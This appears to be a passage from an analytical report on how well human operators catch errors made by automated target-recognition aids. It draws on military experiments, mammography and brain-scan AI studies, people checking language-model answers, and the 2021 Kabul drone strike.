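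The spread of the scores suggests that the observers were not guessing at random between launcher and truck, although a score of 53% is close to chance. If all 20 answers had been random guesses, the observers' scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, but the actual figure was 6. More likely, nearly everyone got some images right and nearly everyone got the others wrong, in which case a second observer would have caught few of the first one's mistakes.

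That also means a few images can change these percentages a lot. See and colleagues started with 87 images and mirrored 11 of them, so the 180 places held at most 98 different images, or about 11 for each combination of site and cue.

Every image contained a launcher, so nobody had to decide that there was no target, as an operator looking at a builder's truck must. The algorithm is also three decades old, and a modern classifier would fail on different images. The experiment therefore can't provide a catch rate for current systems, but someone could measure one by repeating it with a current classifier and reporting the unaided scores separately.

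### When the experimenter chooses the errors

Most other experiments with soldiers use a simulated aid. The experimenter knows what every target is and programs the aid to be wrong at a chosen rate. This makes it easy to compare an aid that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and to collect enough errors to analyse. But if the errors are random, they are equally likely on easy and hard targets, so the covariance between how difficult targets are for the aid and how difficult they are for the person is zero by construction.

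The earlier example of 1,000 civilian objects illustrates the effect on the catch rate. The classifier falsely nominated 58 objects, 40 of which were hard. An experimenter who assigned 58 false nominations at random would put only about six on hard objects.

| | Errors at random | Errors where the classifier makes them |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations of easy objects | 52.2 | 18 |
| False nominations of hard objects | 5.8 | 40 |
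| Catch rate if the operator judges alone | 90.5% | 64% |
| Catch rate if the operator defers on hard objects | 88.5% | 50% |

The last row uses the same deference, which raises the operator's acceptance of hard objects from 50% to 70%. This deference worsens the result by two percentage points with random errors and by 14 with natural errors. So placing errors at random removes shared difficulty and also hides most of the effect of deference, if people defer mainly when they can't identify the object themselves.

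Random errors may also be easier to notice. An operator who sees a box around a woman with a shopping bag in good light learns that the aid is unreliable and may check the next box more carefully, but would not learn this from a box around a man with a hoe at dusk.

The bias can run the other way. If a classifier's real mistakes fall on objects that people find easy, as the algorithm's did in the open field, placing mistakes at random makes operators seem worse at catching them than they really are. Experimenters can't know the direction of the bias until they have tested people on the real mistakes.

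### Live fire at friends and enemies

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) tested a simulated identification aid on a firing range. Twelve American military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, ten targets had an enemy camouflage pattern and five had a friendly one. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds or until a shot hit it. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% being close to dusk.

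The aid imitated a device that sends a signal to a target and detects a reply from a friendly soldier's transponder. The shooter pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown". In some runs, the aid identified all five friends. In others, which Kogler called 60% reliable, it identified three and gave "unknown" for the other two, as it did for every enemy. The soldiers knew before each run how reliable the aid would be.

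With the perfect aid, nobody shot any of the 180 friends that appeared. The next table gives the results for the other runs, added up from Kogler's data for individual soldiers.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Share shot of friends the aid failed to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
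| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The last column is based on the assumption that soldiers shot only friends whom the aid had called "unknown". Kogler does not say which friends they shot, but the assumption fits the data, because nobody shot a friend when the aid recognised all five, and nobody shot more than two friends in a run with the 60% aid.

The aid was clearly useful because it protected the friends it recognised. Soldiers missed about one enemy in ten with or without it, and took no longer to fire when using it. They caught 62% of its failures to recognise a friend when looking through the clearest goggles, and 29% through the darkest.

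Kogler attributes the shootings in poor light to over-reliance. The soldiers reported relying more on the aid as the goggles got darker. With the 60% aid, they put the contribution of their own vision at about 60% through the clearest goggles and about a quarter through the darkest. But through the darkest goggles, they shot 68% of friends when they had no aid, and 71% of the friends the aid failed to recognise when they had one. Over all three light levels, the figures are 46% and 53%. With so few cases, that gap may be chance. The soldiers missed most of the aid's errors in the dark mainly because they could not see well, and over-reliance contributed little, if anything.

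This is close to what one should expect if the device's errors are unrelated to what the soldier sees. Kogler set the number of failures in advance and describes no rule that assigned them to friends who were harder to see. That is reasonably realistic for this device, since a flat battery or a missing transponder does not make a soldier's camouflage harder to recognise. A classifier that used camera images would fail more often on a friend standing in shadow, whom the shooter would also be more likely to misidentify. It might also wrongly answer "enemy", which could mislead people more than "unknown" does.

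### Boxes that carry a hint

A box can influence an operator even if it has no label. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without an aid that highlighted some of the people. They varied whether the aid was more likely to highlight hostile people, friendly people or both equally.

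Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes this group's experiments. Screens surrounded the soldier, who looked through the sight of a modified rifle and saw yellow boxes around some of the figures. The soldier knew beforehand how reliable the aid was, usually between 50% and 100%.

Suppose half the figures are hostile, and the aid boxes 90% of the hostile figures and 60% of the friendly ones. A boxed figure is then 1.5 times as likely to be hostile as friendly, before the soldier has looked at the uniform. If both mistakes are equally bad, the soldier should call a boxed figure hostile unless a friendly figure is at least 1.5 times as likely as a hostile one to look that way. Without the aid, the soldier should call a figure hostile only if a hostile figure is more likely than a friendly one to look that way.

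Reiner and colleagues found that soldiers shifted their threshold in the direction of the aid's bias, but by less than the ideal amount. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", where beta is the threshold. The aid improved detection, especially at night. Soldiers also told friends from enemies more accurately among highlighted figures than among the rest, perhaps because the box left them more time to look.

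The ideal user in this example would make fewer mistakes overall but would shoot more of the friends whom the aid happened to box. So some of the remaining errors result from using good evidence sensibly. Hollands told Motherboard that soldiers who knew about the bias identified more targets in line with it. Telling soldiers about the bias should raise total accuracy, but they would catch fewer of the errors in which an aid that favours enemies boxes a friend.

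The detection system in these experiments was hypothetical, so the researchers' settings determined its hits and misses, not the difficulty a real algorithm would have in detecting particular figures. The settings deliberately tied errors to whether a figure was friendly or hostile, not to how hard it was to recognise. Jamieson concluded that designers could build an aid that "doesn't have to be perfect" if soldiers understand its limits. That may be right for detection, but the claim needs to be tested with naturally occurring errors before it is applied to identification. Hollands said the group planned field trials with real algorithms on real weapons.

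### Augmented reality in the US Army

Two recent US Army experiments showed the boxes in a virtual-reality headset to simulate displays that soldiers might wear. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reports on 40 male soldiers who guarded an entry point. In each trial, one soldier approached among civilians, and the participant had to decide from the camouflage whether to shoot the soldier or let them pass. The researchers made some uniforms ambiguous by blending the friendly and enemy patterns. The approaching soldier had a yellow box, a soft yellow glow or no highlight, depending on the block of trials.

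The errors in this experiment were random by design. Each civilian had a one-in-three chance of being highlighted, so about three or four false highlights were in view at once. Participants knew this and had instructions to ignore them. They also couldn't shoot a civilian, because both triggers referred only to the approaching soldier. The experiment studied clutter and attention, and can't show how often a false highlight leads to a death.

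Highlighting had no clear effect on mistakes about the approaching soldier, which makes sense because both sides got the same highlight. The clarity of the camouflage mattered far more. Participants were wrong 6.6% of the time when the pattern was pure, 12.2% when it was a 65% blend and 50% when it was a 51% blend. They also misjudged friends about twice as often as enemies (31% against 15%). A classifier that read the same 51% blend would also have had little information to tell the sides apart, so it might well have misidentified the same uniforms. The experiment did not simulate this possibility, because it highlighted civilians at random.

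*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) added a simulated threat estimate to the box. A bar or a row of ten dots above the approaching soldier showed the estimate on a scale from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the soldier came closer. The analysis covered 29 soldiers, who answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the 2022 study, because the researchers had added points and a small risk of being shot.

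This aid's error rate was 40% for soldiers who started far away and 30% for those who started near. People also had more trouble at a distance. The experiment therefore made some targets harder for both the aid and people, though distance is the only source of this shared difficulty that Gardony and colleagues describe.

Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that the threat display changed the overall error rate, but it did seem to change which mistakes people made about distant soldiers in unambiguous camouflage. With a plain box, 18% of participants' "enemy" decisions about these soldiers were wrong, which means shooting a friend. The figure was 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. The researchers infer that participants trusted the estimate more when they could see less, and so dropped their usual caution about calling someone an enemy.

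That would mean operators deferred to the aid just where it was weakest. But the evidence is thin, because the plausible ranges, 6% to 34% for the plain box and 20% to 47% for the dots, overlap. Gardony and colleagues also don't separate the trials in which the estimate pointed to the wrong answer, so their results can't be used to calculate how often operators caught these errors.

### How reliable an aid must be before it helps

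*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017), a dissertation at George Mason University, examined how accurate an aid must be to avoid making soldiers worse at finding and identifying vehicles than they would be alone. The threshold varied with the range of the targets, whether the aid tended to miss targets or raise false alarms, whether the soldier had to find a vehicle or name its type, and which measure of performance was used. The single threshold of 70% from an earlier pooled analysis of automation experiments therefore mostly did not hold for these tasks.

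In the older experiments that See and colleagues reviewed, aids also helped more when they made fewer errors. In a 1986 radar simulation, people designated the right target 67% of the time without an aid and 90% of the time with one that added one false alarm to each image. They did no better than unaided when the aid added three false alarms. In a later experiment on identifying ships, aids that were right 70% or 90% of the time improved accuracy significantly, but one that was right 50% of the time did not. In another experiment, an accurate aid helped most when the image was badly distorted.

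A simple model explains why no single threshold could work. Suppose an operator is right with probability a when working alone, the aid is right with probability r, and the operator copies the aid a share d of the time, regardless of the case. Then

accuracy with the aid = d × r + (1 − d) × a

Operators who copy an aid regardless of how sure they are become more accurate only if the aid is more accurate than they are on their own. In the radar images, the operators' own accuracy was 95% in an open field and 63% among pines. Operators who copy the aid mainly when unsure can benefit from an aid less accurate than they are.

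The formula contains no term for the overlap between the operator's errors and the aid's. Suppose an operator who is right 80% of the time alone copies an aid that is right 90% of the time in half of all cases. Accuracy rises to 85% whether or not the two tend to make errors on the same cases. If their errors are independent, the operator rejects 40% of the aid's mistakes. If the operator alone would be right on only half of the cases the aid gets wrong, the operator rejects 25%. Reporting only the rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% does not distinguish between these situations, and in both the operator catches fewer of the aid's mistakes than they would alone.

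Operators may not notice changes in their own performance. Monfort found that factors that strongly affected performance had weaker effects on how much people trusted the aid and how hard they felt they were working. In an experiment that Kogler describes, students searching photographs for camouflaged soldiers relied on an aid too much more often than they relied on it too little, even when it was only 60% reliable.

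### Automation bias in survey experiments

Psychologists call the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants *automation bias*. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Deference is broader because it also includes moving towards the machine's answer for good reasons. An operator who follows a very accurate classifier will confirm some of its false nominations even without being biased.

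In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, an online survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

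Across the 2024 sample, people were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias also varied with experience of AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and become better calibrated as they learn more.

To compare civilians with the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people from the 2024 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the young civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been tested and 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference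 to them.

This evidence about cadets is encouraging but has limits. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would give, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but probably not all.

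Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That rejection rate is doubtful. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 1,592 rounds for the civilians is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%, or 1,580). If the analysis included all of those rounds, it counted people as rejecting correct advice when they answered correctly, received advice that matched their answer, and kept it.

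The same count affects the figures for wrong advice. Cadets can only switch when the AI disagrees with their first answer. If a cadet misidentifies the aircraft and the AI then makes the same mistake, the cadet keeps the wrong answer and the analysis records no automation bias. If cadets were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, then in 100 rounds with wrong advice they would start with the AI's wrong answer in 23 and switch to it in another eight. About 31 final answers would be wrong, and in most of those cases the cadet would not have deferred to the AI.

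Those 23 are not evidence of shared difficulty either. The survey randomized whether the advice was right, so the AI was as likely to be wrong about an aircraft in plain view as about one that was hard to identify, and people's mistakes coincided with the AI's only as often as chance predicts. If a real classifier had trouble with the same views as people, the number would be above 23. Kahn and colleagues also left out the harder rounds, with one of the three features completely hidden, because participants could not check the advice there. That was a sensible way to isolate automation bias, but it removed the images most like a man behind a wall.

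The survey may understate how much operators defer to classifiers in the field. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the classifier's nomination first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and no fielded classifier is that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a classifier identify 200 trucks in a row correctly has better reason than any cadet in the survey to accept its next answer.

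## Evidence from medicine and other human-AI teams

In most of the experiments with soldiers, the researchers chose where the aid would make mistakes, so there was no reason to expect the mistakes to fall on hard cases. Breast screening comes closer to a real test of confirmation. Since 1998, radiologists have been able to use commercial software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The software makes its own mistakes, biopsies and later check-ups show whether the patient had cancer, and the same radiologist can read the same X-rays with and without the marks.

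These studies can test the claim that human review removes a machine's easy mistakes and leaves the hard ones. If the claim is true, the machine makes some of its mistakes on cases that people also find hard, and people catch a smaller share of those mistakes than of the others.

### Fifty readers, with and without the marks

In a British trial, 50 professional mammogram readers examined X-rays of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Each reader judged every case once with marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker and once without. On average, the marks had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests.

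Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out in that average. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers that reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled.

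| Share of cancers caught | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, without marks | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers, without marks | 92% | 40% |
| Software alone | 82% | 27% |

The researchers sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them, so readers were bound to do worse on the harder ones. The sorting did not guarantee that the software would do worse on them too. The published tables differ on whether the software correctly marked 41 or 45 of the 60 cancers, a discrepancy that could narrow the gap but not eliminate it.

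The software missed 19 cancers, by the count in the table, and 11 of them were among the harder 15. If the 44 readers' mistakes were otherwise unrelated to the software's, then by a rough calculation each reader working alone would catch about 55% of those 19, compared with 75% of all the cancers.

The marks led the 44 less skilled readers to catch 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, and the six most skilled to catch 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. Those six then caught about 26% of the harder cancers, less than the other readers caught without help. Out of 3,000 decisions about cancers, about 32 correct decisions were gained and 13 lost, so it isn't surprising that the average hardly changed.

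The loss among the best readers is the weaker of these findings. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, and 13 decisions by six people is not many. Readers selected for doing best without the marks would also tend to do slightly worse on another reading by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the relationship between skill and the share of cancers a reader caught was not significant, but it was close (p = 0.08).

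### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The trial included too few of the software's misses to show how readers respond to them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set included 30 cancers, only ten of which the software had marked correctly. Twenty readers saw the X-rays with the software's output and caught 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases or the software caused this low rate, the researchers gave the same X-rays, without the output, to 19 other readers.

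| What the software had done | Cancers caught without its output | Cancers caught with its output |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing (9) | 46% | 21% |

The middle column reflects only shared difficulty, because those readers never saw the software's output. They still missed over half of the cancers it had left unmarked. Experienced readers judged six cancers probably undetectable. When those are excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers are 54% without the output and 33% with it.

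The drop from 46% to 21% looks like deference, but part of it may reflect differences between the two groups of readers, because the researchers could not assign them at random. The group with the software also did nine points worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, and the marks are unlikely to have caused that. This gap could be due to chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves about 16 of the 25 points as the effect of missing marks, and only 4 of the 13 points as the effect of marks in the wrong place.

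A later experiment by Taplin and colleagues avoids this problem because the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software. According to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, the radiologists did better with the software on visible cancers that it marked and worse on those it didn't.

The most likely explanation is that readers were reassured when the software marked nothing. The 20 readers had used the same software in the British trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and the researchers did not warn the readers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software was missing the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. Operators who take a familiar classifier to a new district may be just as slow to notice that it performs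 worse there.

### Marks on healthy tissue

An unmarked cancer resembles a target that the classifier never nominated, which an operator who only confirms nominations cannot recover. A mark on healthy tissue is a closer parallel to a false nomination, but there is less evidence about such marks.

Alberdi and colleagues went back to 5,839 written reports from the British trial to see which feature of each X-ray had worried the reader. According to *Computer Aided Detection*, readers were more likely to call a harmless feature cancer if the software had marked it, and this effect was larger than the benefit of correct marks. About 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer were based on a harmless feature, with or without the software. The trial had counted those decisions as correct. A test of operators could make the same mistake if it scored only whether they confirmed the right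 vehicles, without recording what they had seen.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used modern software in an arrangement much like nomination and confirmation. A first reader, either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. A second radiologist then accepted or dismissed the marks and could add new ones. The table shows how often the second readers corrected three kinds of false marks made by the AI.

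| What the AI had marked | False marks | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (coarse specks of calcium) | 46 | 29 (63%) |
| Benign microcalcifications (fine specks of calcium) | 177 | 81 (46%) |
| Benign masses | 42 | 9 (21%) |

This is the most direct support for the claim that review leaves the hard mistakes. Coarse calcium is usually easy to recognise as harmless, whereas a benign mass can look much like a tumour. But Sossavi and colleagues did not measure how often the second readers would have flagged those masses without the AI's mark, so it is an inference that the false marks on masses survived because the masses were hard to judge. Review also leaves many mistakes that should be easy to catch, since more than a third of the false marks on coarse calcium survived.

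Their published counts also show that multiplying the two readers' error rates would have greatly underestimated how often both raised a false alarm. Second readers flagged 18% of all breasts without cancer. If their errors had been independent of the first readers', they would have agreed with about 72 of the 394 false alarms, but they agreed with 201. They flagged only 5.5% of the healthy breasts that the first reader had passed. The counts combine human and AI first readers, and they don't show how much of the agreement came from shared difficulty and how much from deference to the first reader. The second readers also dismissed 13 of 316 correct findings.

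More encouragingly, the odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI. An AI's mistakes may also look stranger to a radiologist than a colleague's do, which would fit the finding that people's errors resemble other people's more than they resemble an image classifier's. The analysis accounted for whether the first reading was right, but not for how convincing a wrong one was. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

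In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on the same brain scans with and without AI findings, a comparison that Sossavi and colleagues lacked. When the AI's finding was false, the least experienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups did about equally well without the AI, so the least experienced readers did worse with it because they deferred to it more, not because they found the scans harder. With only 30 readings per group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

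Dratsch and colleagues found that experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

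These results are compatible with the British trial, in which the best readers lost the most, because deference can do harm only on cases that a reader would have got right alone. On the hardest British cancers, the less skilled readers had few correct answers to lose. On the brain scans, beginners had as many correct answers to lose as experts and were more easily persuaded. An army should therefore not assume that its best operators are safe from a classifier's mistakes, especially on objects that only they can identify.

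Even operators who recognise an object correctly may follow a classifier's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes received wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases that they had put in the right diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. An operator could likewise see that the supposed launcher is probably a load of pipes and confirm the nomination anyway.

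### What modern software finds that people miss

The software in the British trial is more than two decades old, and modern systems find some of the cancers that people miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025), which covers screening in Norway, the AI put 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening into its highest-risk tenth of examinations. It also put 38% of interval cancers there, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, after radiologists had passed the X-ray.

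So the AI did much worse on the cancers that people hadn't found, as we would expect if both find the same cancers difficult, but it still flagged more than a third of them. Both figures need care, partly because many interval cancers are not human mistakes. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists who reviewed 46 of them judged that 41% had shown no sign at screening. The AI in that study marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in another 11, so a high risk score doesn't always mean the AI has found the cancer. Results can also be much worse for unusual patients. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), a different AI tool located only 3 of 18 cancers that screening had missed in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips.

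*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, while those the human readers missed had a median of 21 millimetres. This difference is promising because it suggests that the two look for different things. But the researchers chose these cancers because of the disagreement, so the study can't show how often a person and an AI miss the same cancer.

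### People checking a language model

Medical images are closer to targeting than anything else in this section, but the largest set of matched human and AI judgements comes from the text tasks that Shi and colleagues used. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people were 36.7% accurate without its suggestions and 20.6% accurate with them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people with the suggestions did 7.3 percentage points better on the items that Sonnet got right.

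Unaided people were a better check on Sonnet than Google's Gemini was. Errors by people and a model had a correlation (phi) of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Sonnet and Gemini. The published accuracies imply that unaided people were right on about 37% of Sonnet's errors, and Gemini on about 24%. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, they were no better a check than Gemini.

Shi and colleagues do not treat the comparison as causal, because different people judged the items with and without suggestions, and there is no record of random assignment. The model that advised people also didn't fully match the one they were scored against. On one set of 300 factual questions, the Sonnet that took the test could search the web, but the one that made suggestions could not. People's accuracy on those questions fell by 26.3 points. That alone accounts for a two-point drop in the overall score,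 so the suggestions helped slightly on the other tasks combined. But it explains little of the fall in accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong, because that fall amounts to about 220 items, and Sonnet probably got fewer than 60 of the factual questions wrong.

Sonnet's candidate answers appeared in random order, and people did not know which one it had ranked first. When the top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, those who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection task, and 16% of the time on a task about which reply a user had liked better. They can't have been following Sonnet's ranking, so its wrong answer must have appealed to them for another reason, perhaps because the short explanation beside it was persuasive. Showing an operator both "launcher" and "flatbed truck" may therefore help less than one would hope.

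Shi and colleagues also found kinds of error that people catch very well. On items that asked whether an AI assistant had been honest in reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged honest, while people wrongly called only two deceptive that Sonnet judged honest. On one group of tasks for a household robot, people refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People's accuracy on unsafe plans for the robot still fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions.

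Some teams did better than either member alone. On the held-out factual questions, Sonnet was right 81.2% of the time and unaided people 80.4%, while a rule that chose between their answers scored 86.2%. Such gains were unusual, and across 260 combinations of task and method, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap with a different model, GPT-5-mini. On questions about science, long documents and deception, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a group of people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. This means people were right on about 29% of the items the model got wrong, well below their overall accuracy. Choosing between the two answers by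 confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

Their results on assistance were milder than those of Shi and colleagues. On items where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Unaided people answered only 28.4% of these items correctly, so they had few correct answers to lose. Both groups of researchers recruited people online rather than experts, who might have caught more of the model's errors.

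### How overlapping errors limit a team

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports that researchers usually fail to find it in experiments, citing a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The paper also describes a 2022 model by Steyvers and colleagues, which combines a person's confidence with an AI's and gives conditions under which the pair outperforms a team of several people or several AIs. This is relevant to whether a classifier's second judge should be a person or another classifier, and the correlations of 0.41 and 0.60 favour the person.

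Byun and Wilder ask when people can be certain of gaining from an AI whose accuracy they don't know. In their model, a person estimates some true quantity θ. The person's estimate is φ_H and the AI's is φ_AI. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person is sure of, and γ the largest covariance between the two judges' errors that the person can't rule out. A gain is certain only if

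γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that comes from error. The guaranteed reduction in the person's mean squared error is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by the variance of the AI's estimates.

Suppose that half of the variation in the person's estimates is error, δ is 0.4, and both the truth and the AI's estimates have a variance of 1. The person's mean squared error is then 0.5. If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated, the AI is guaranteed to reduce that by 0.04. If γ is 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.01, and if γ is 0.2, no reduction is guaranteed.

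People who know exactly how accurate the AI is, and how its errors relate to their own, can gain from any new information it has, even when the errors are positively correlated. Overlapping errors therefore do the most harm when nobody has tested the AI on the kind of case at hand, such as when a classifier is first used on a new front.

In real data, Byun and Wilder found error correlations between people and GPT-5 models of 0.963 for forecasts of events and 0.216 for forecasts of social-science experiments. The higher figure probably exaggerates the overlap, because two forecasters who always answer 50% to yes-or-no questions will have identical errors even if they work independently. Byun and Wilder's model also concerns the accuracy of numerical estimates, so it can't be used to predict how many false nominations an operator will catch.

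### From X-rays to targets

The next table shows how often people were right on cases the machine got wrong. The row for mammograms combines unmarked and wrongly marked cancers, and the row for brain scans combines the results of all nine readers.

| Study | People's accuracy on all cases, unaided | On the machine's errors, unaided | On the machine's errors, with its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with cancer (Alberdi and colleagues) | 68% | 57% | 39% |
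| Brain scans with false AI findings (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*) | Not available | 62% | 44% |
| Text, Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Text, Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Text, GPT-5-mini (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) | 49.9% | 29% | No comparable figure |

Researchers have repeatedly found that people do worse on cases a machine gets wrong than on other cases, even when they haven't seen its answer. They usually do worse still when they have seen it. The cause of this second drop is less certain, because in the studies in the table, only the brain-scan readers judged the same cases with and without the machine's answer.

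The claim that the surviving mistakes are the hard ones is partly an inference. Only Povyakalo and colleagues scored difficulty from unaided readers' results, and only for missed cancers. For false marks, the evidence is that radiologists corrected some kinds three times as often as others. None of these studies tested people on trucks, rifles or thermal images.

These effects probably run in the same direction in targeting, because their causes are not specific to medicine. An operator and a classifier can both lack a clear view, and a gunner can trust a wrong label on the screen as easily as a radiologist can. The catch rates do not carry over, and an operator's could be higher or lower. Radiologists who are unsure about a false mark can accept it as a precaution, because the woman then has further tests. For an operator who worries about civilians, the cautious choice is to reject the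 nomination, so operators with time and clear orders might dismiss more false marks than radiologists do. Operators who fear that an enemy is about to fire have an incentive to accept the nomination, and once they strike, no further test can prevent the error.

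## What investigated strikes can show

Unlike the experiments, investigated strikes involved real weapons, real targets and operators who knew that people could die. But investigations usually start only after a strike appears to have gone wrong, and armies keep most of the records secret.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States later called it a "tragic mistake" (Crootof, 2026). There are no reports that a classifier proposed the car as a target, so the case shows a mistake people can make without one.

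Intelligence had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla, and analysts followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The analysts saw men load what were probably water containers and took them for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss.

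Longer observation can make this kind of mistake worse. Suppose the analysts start with odds of 1 to 4 that the car carries a bomb. They then see five events, such as a stop at an office or men lifting heavy containers, that are as likely with an aid worker as with a bomber. The odds should stay at 1 to 4. If the analysts treat each event as twice as likely with a bomber, the odds double five times to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. So watching a man before he steps behind a wall helps an operator only if the operator interprets the man's actions fairly.

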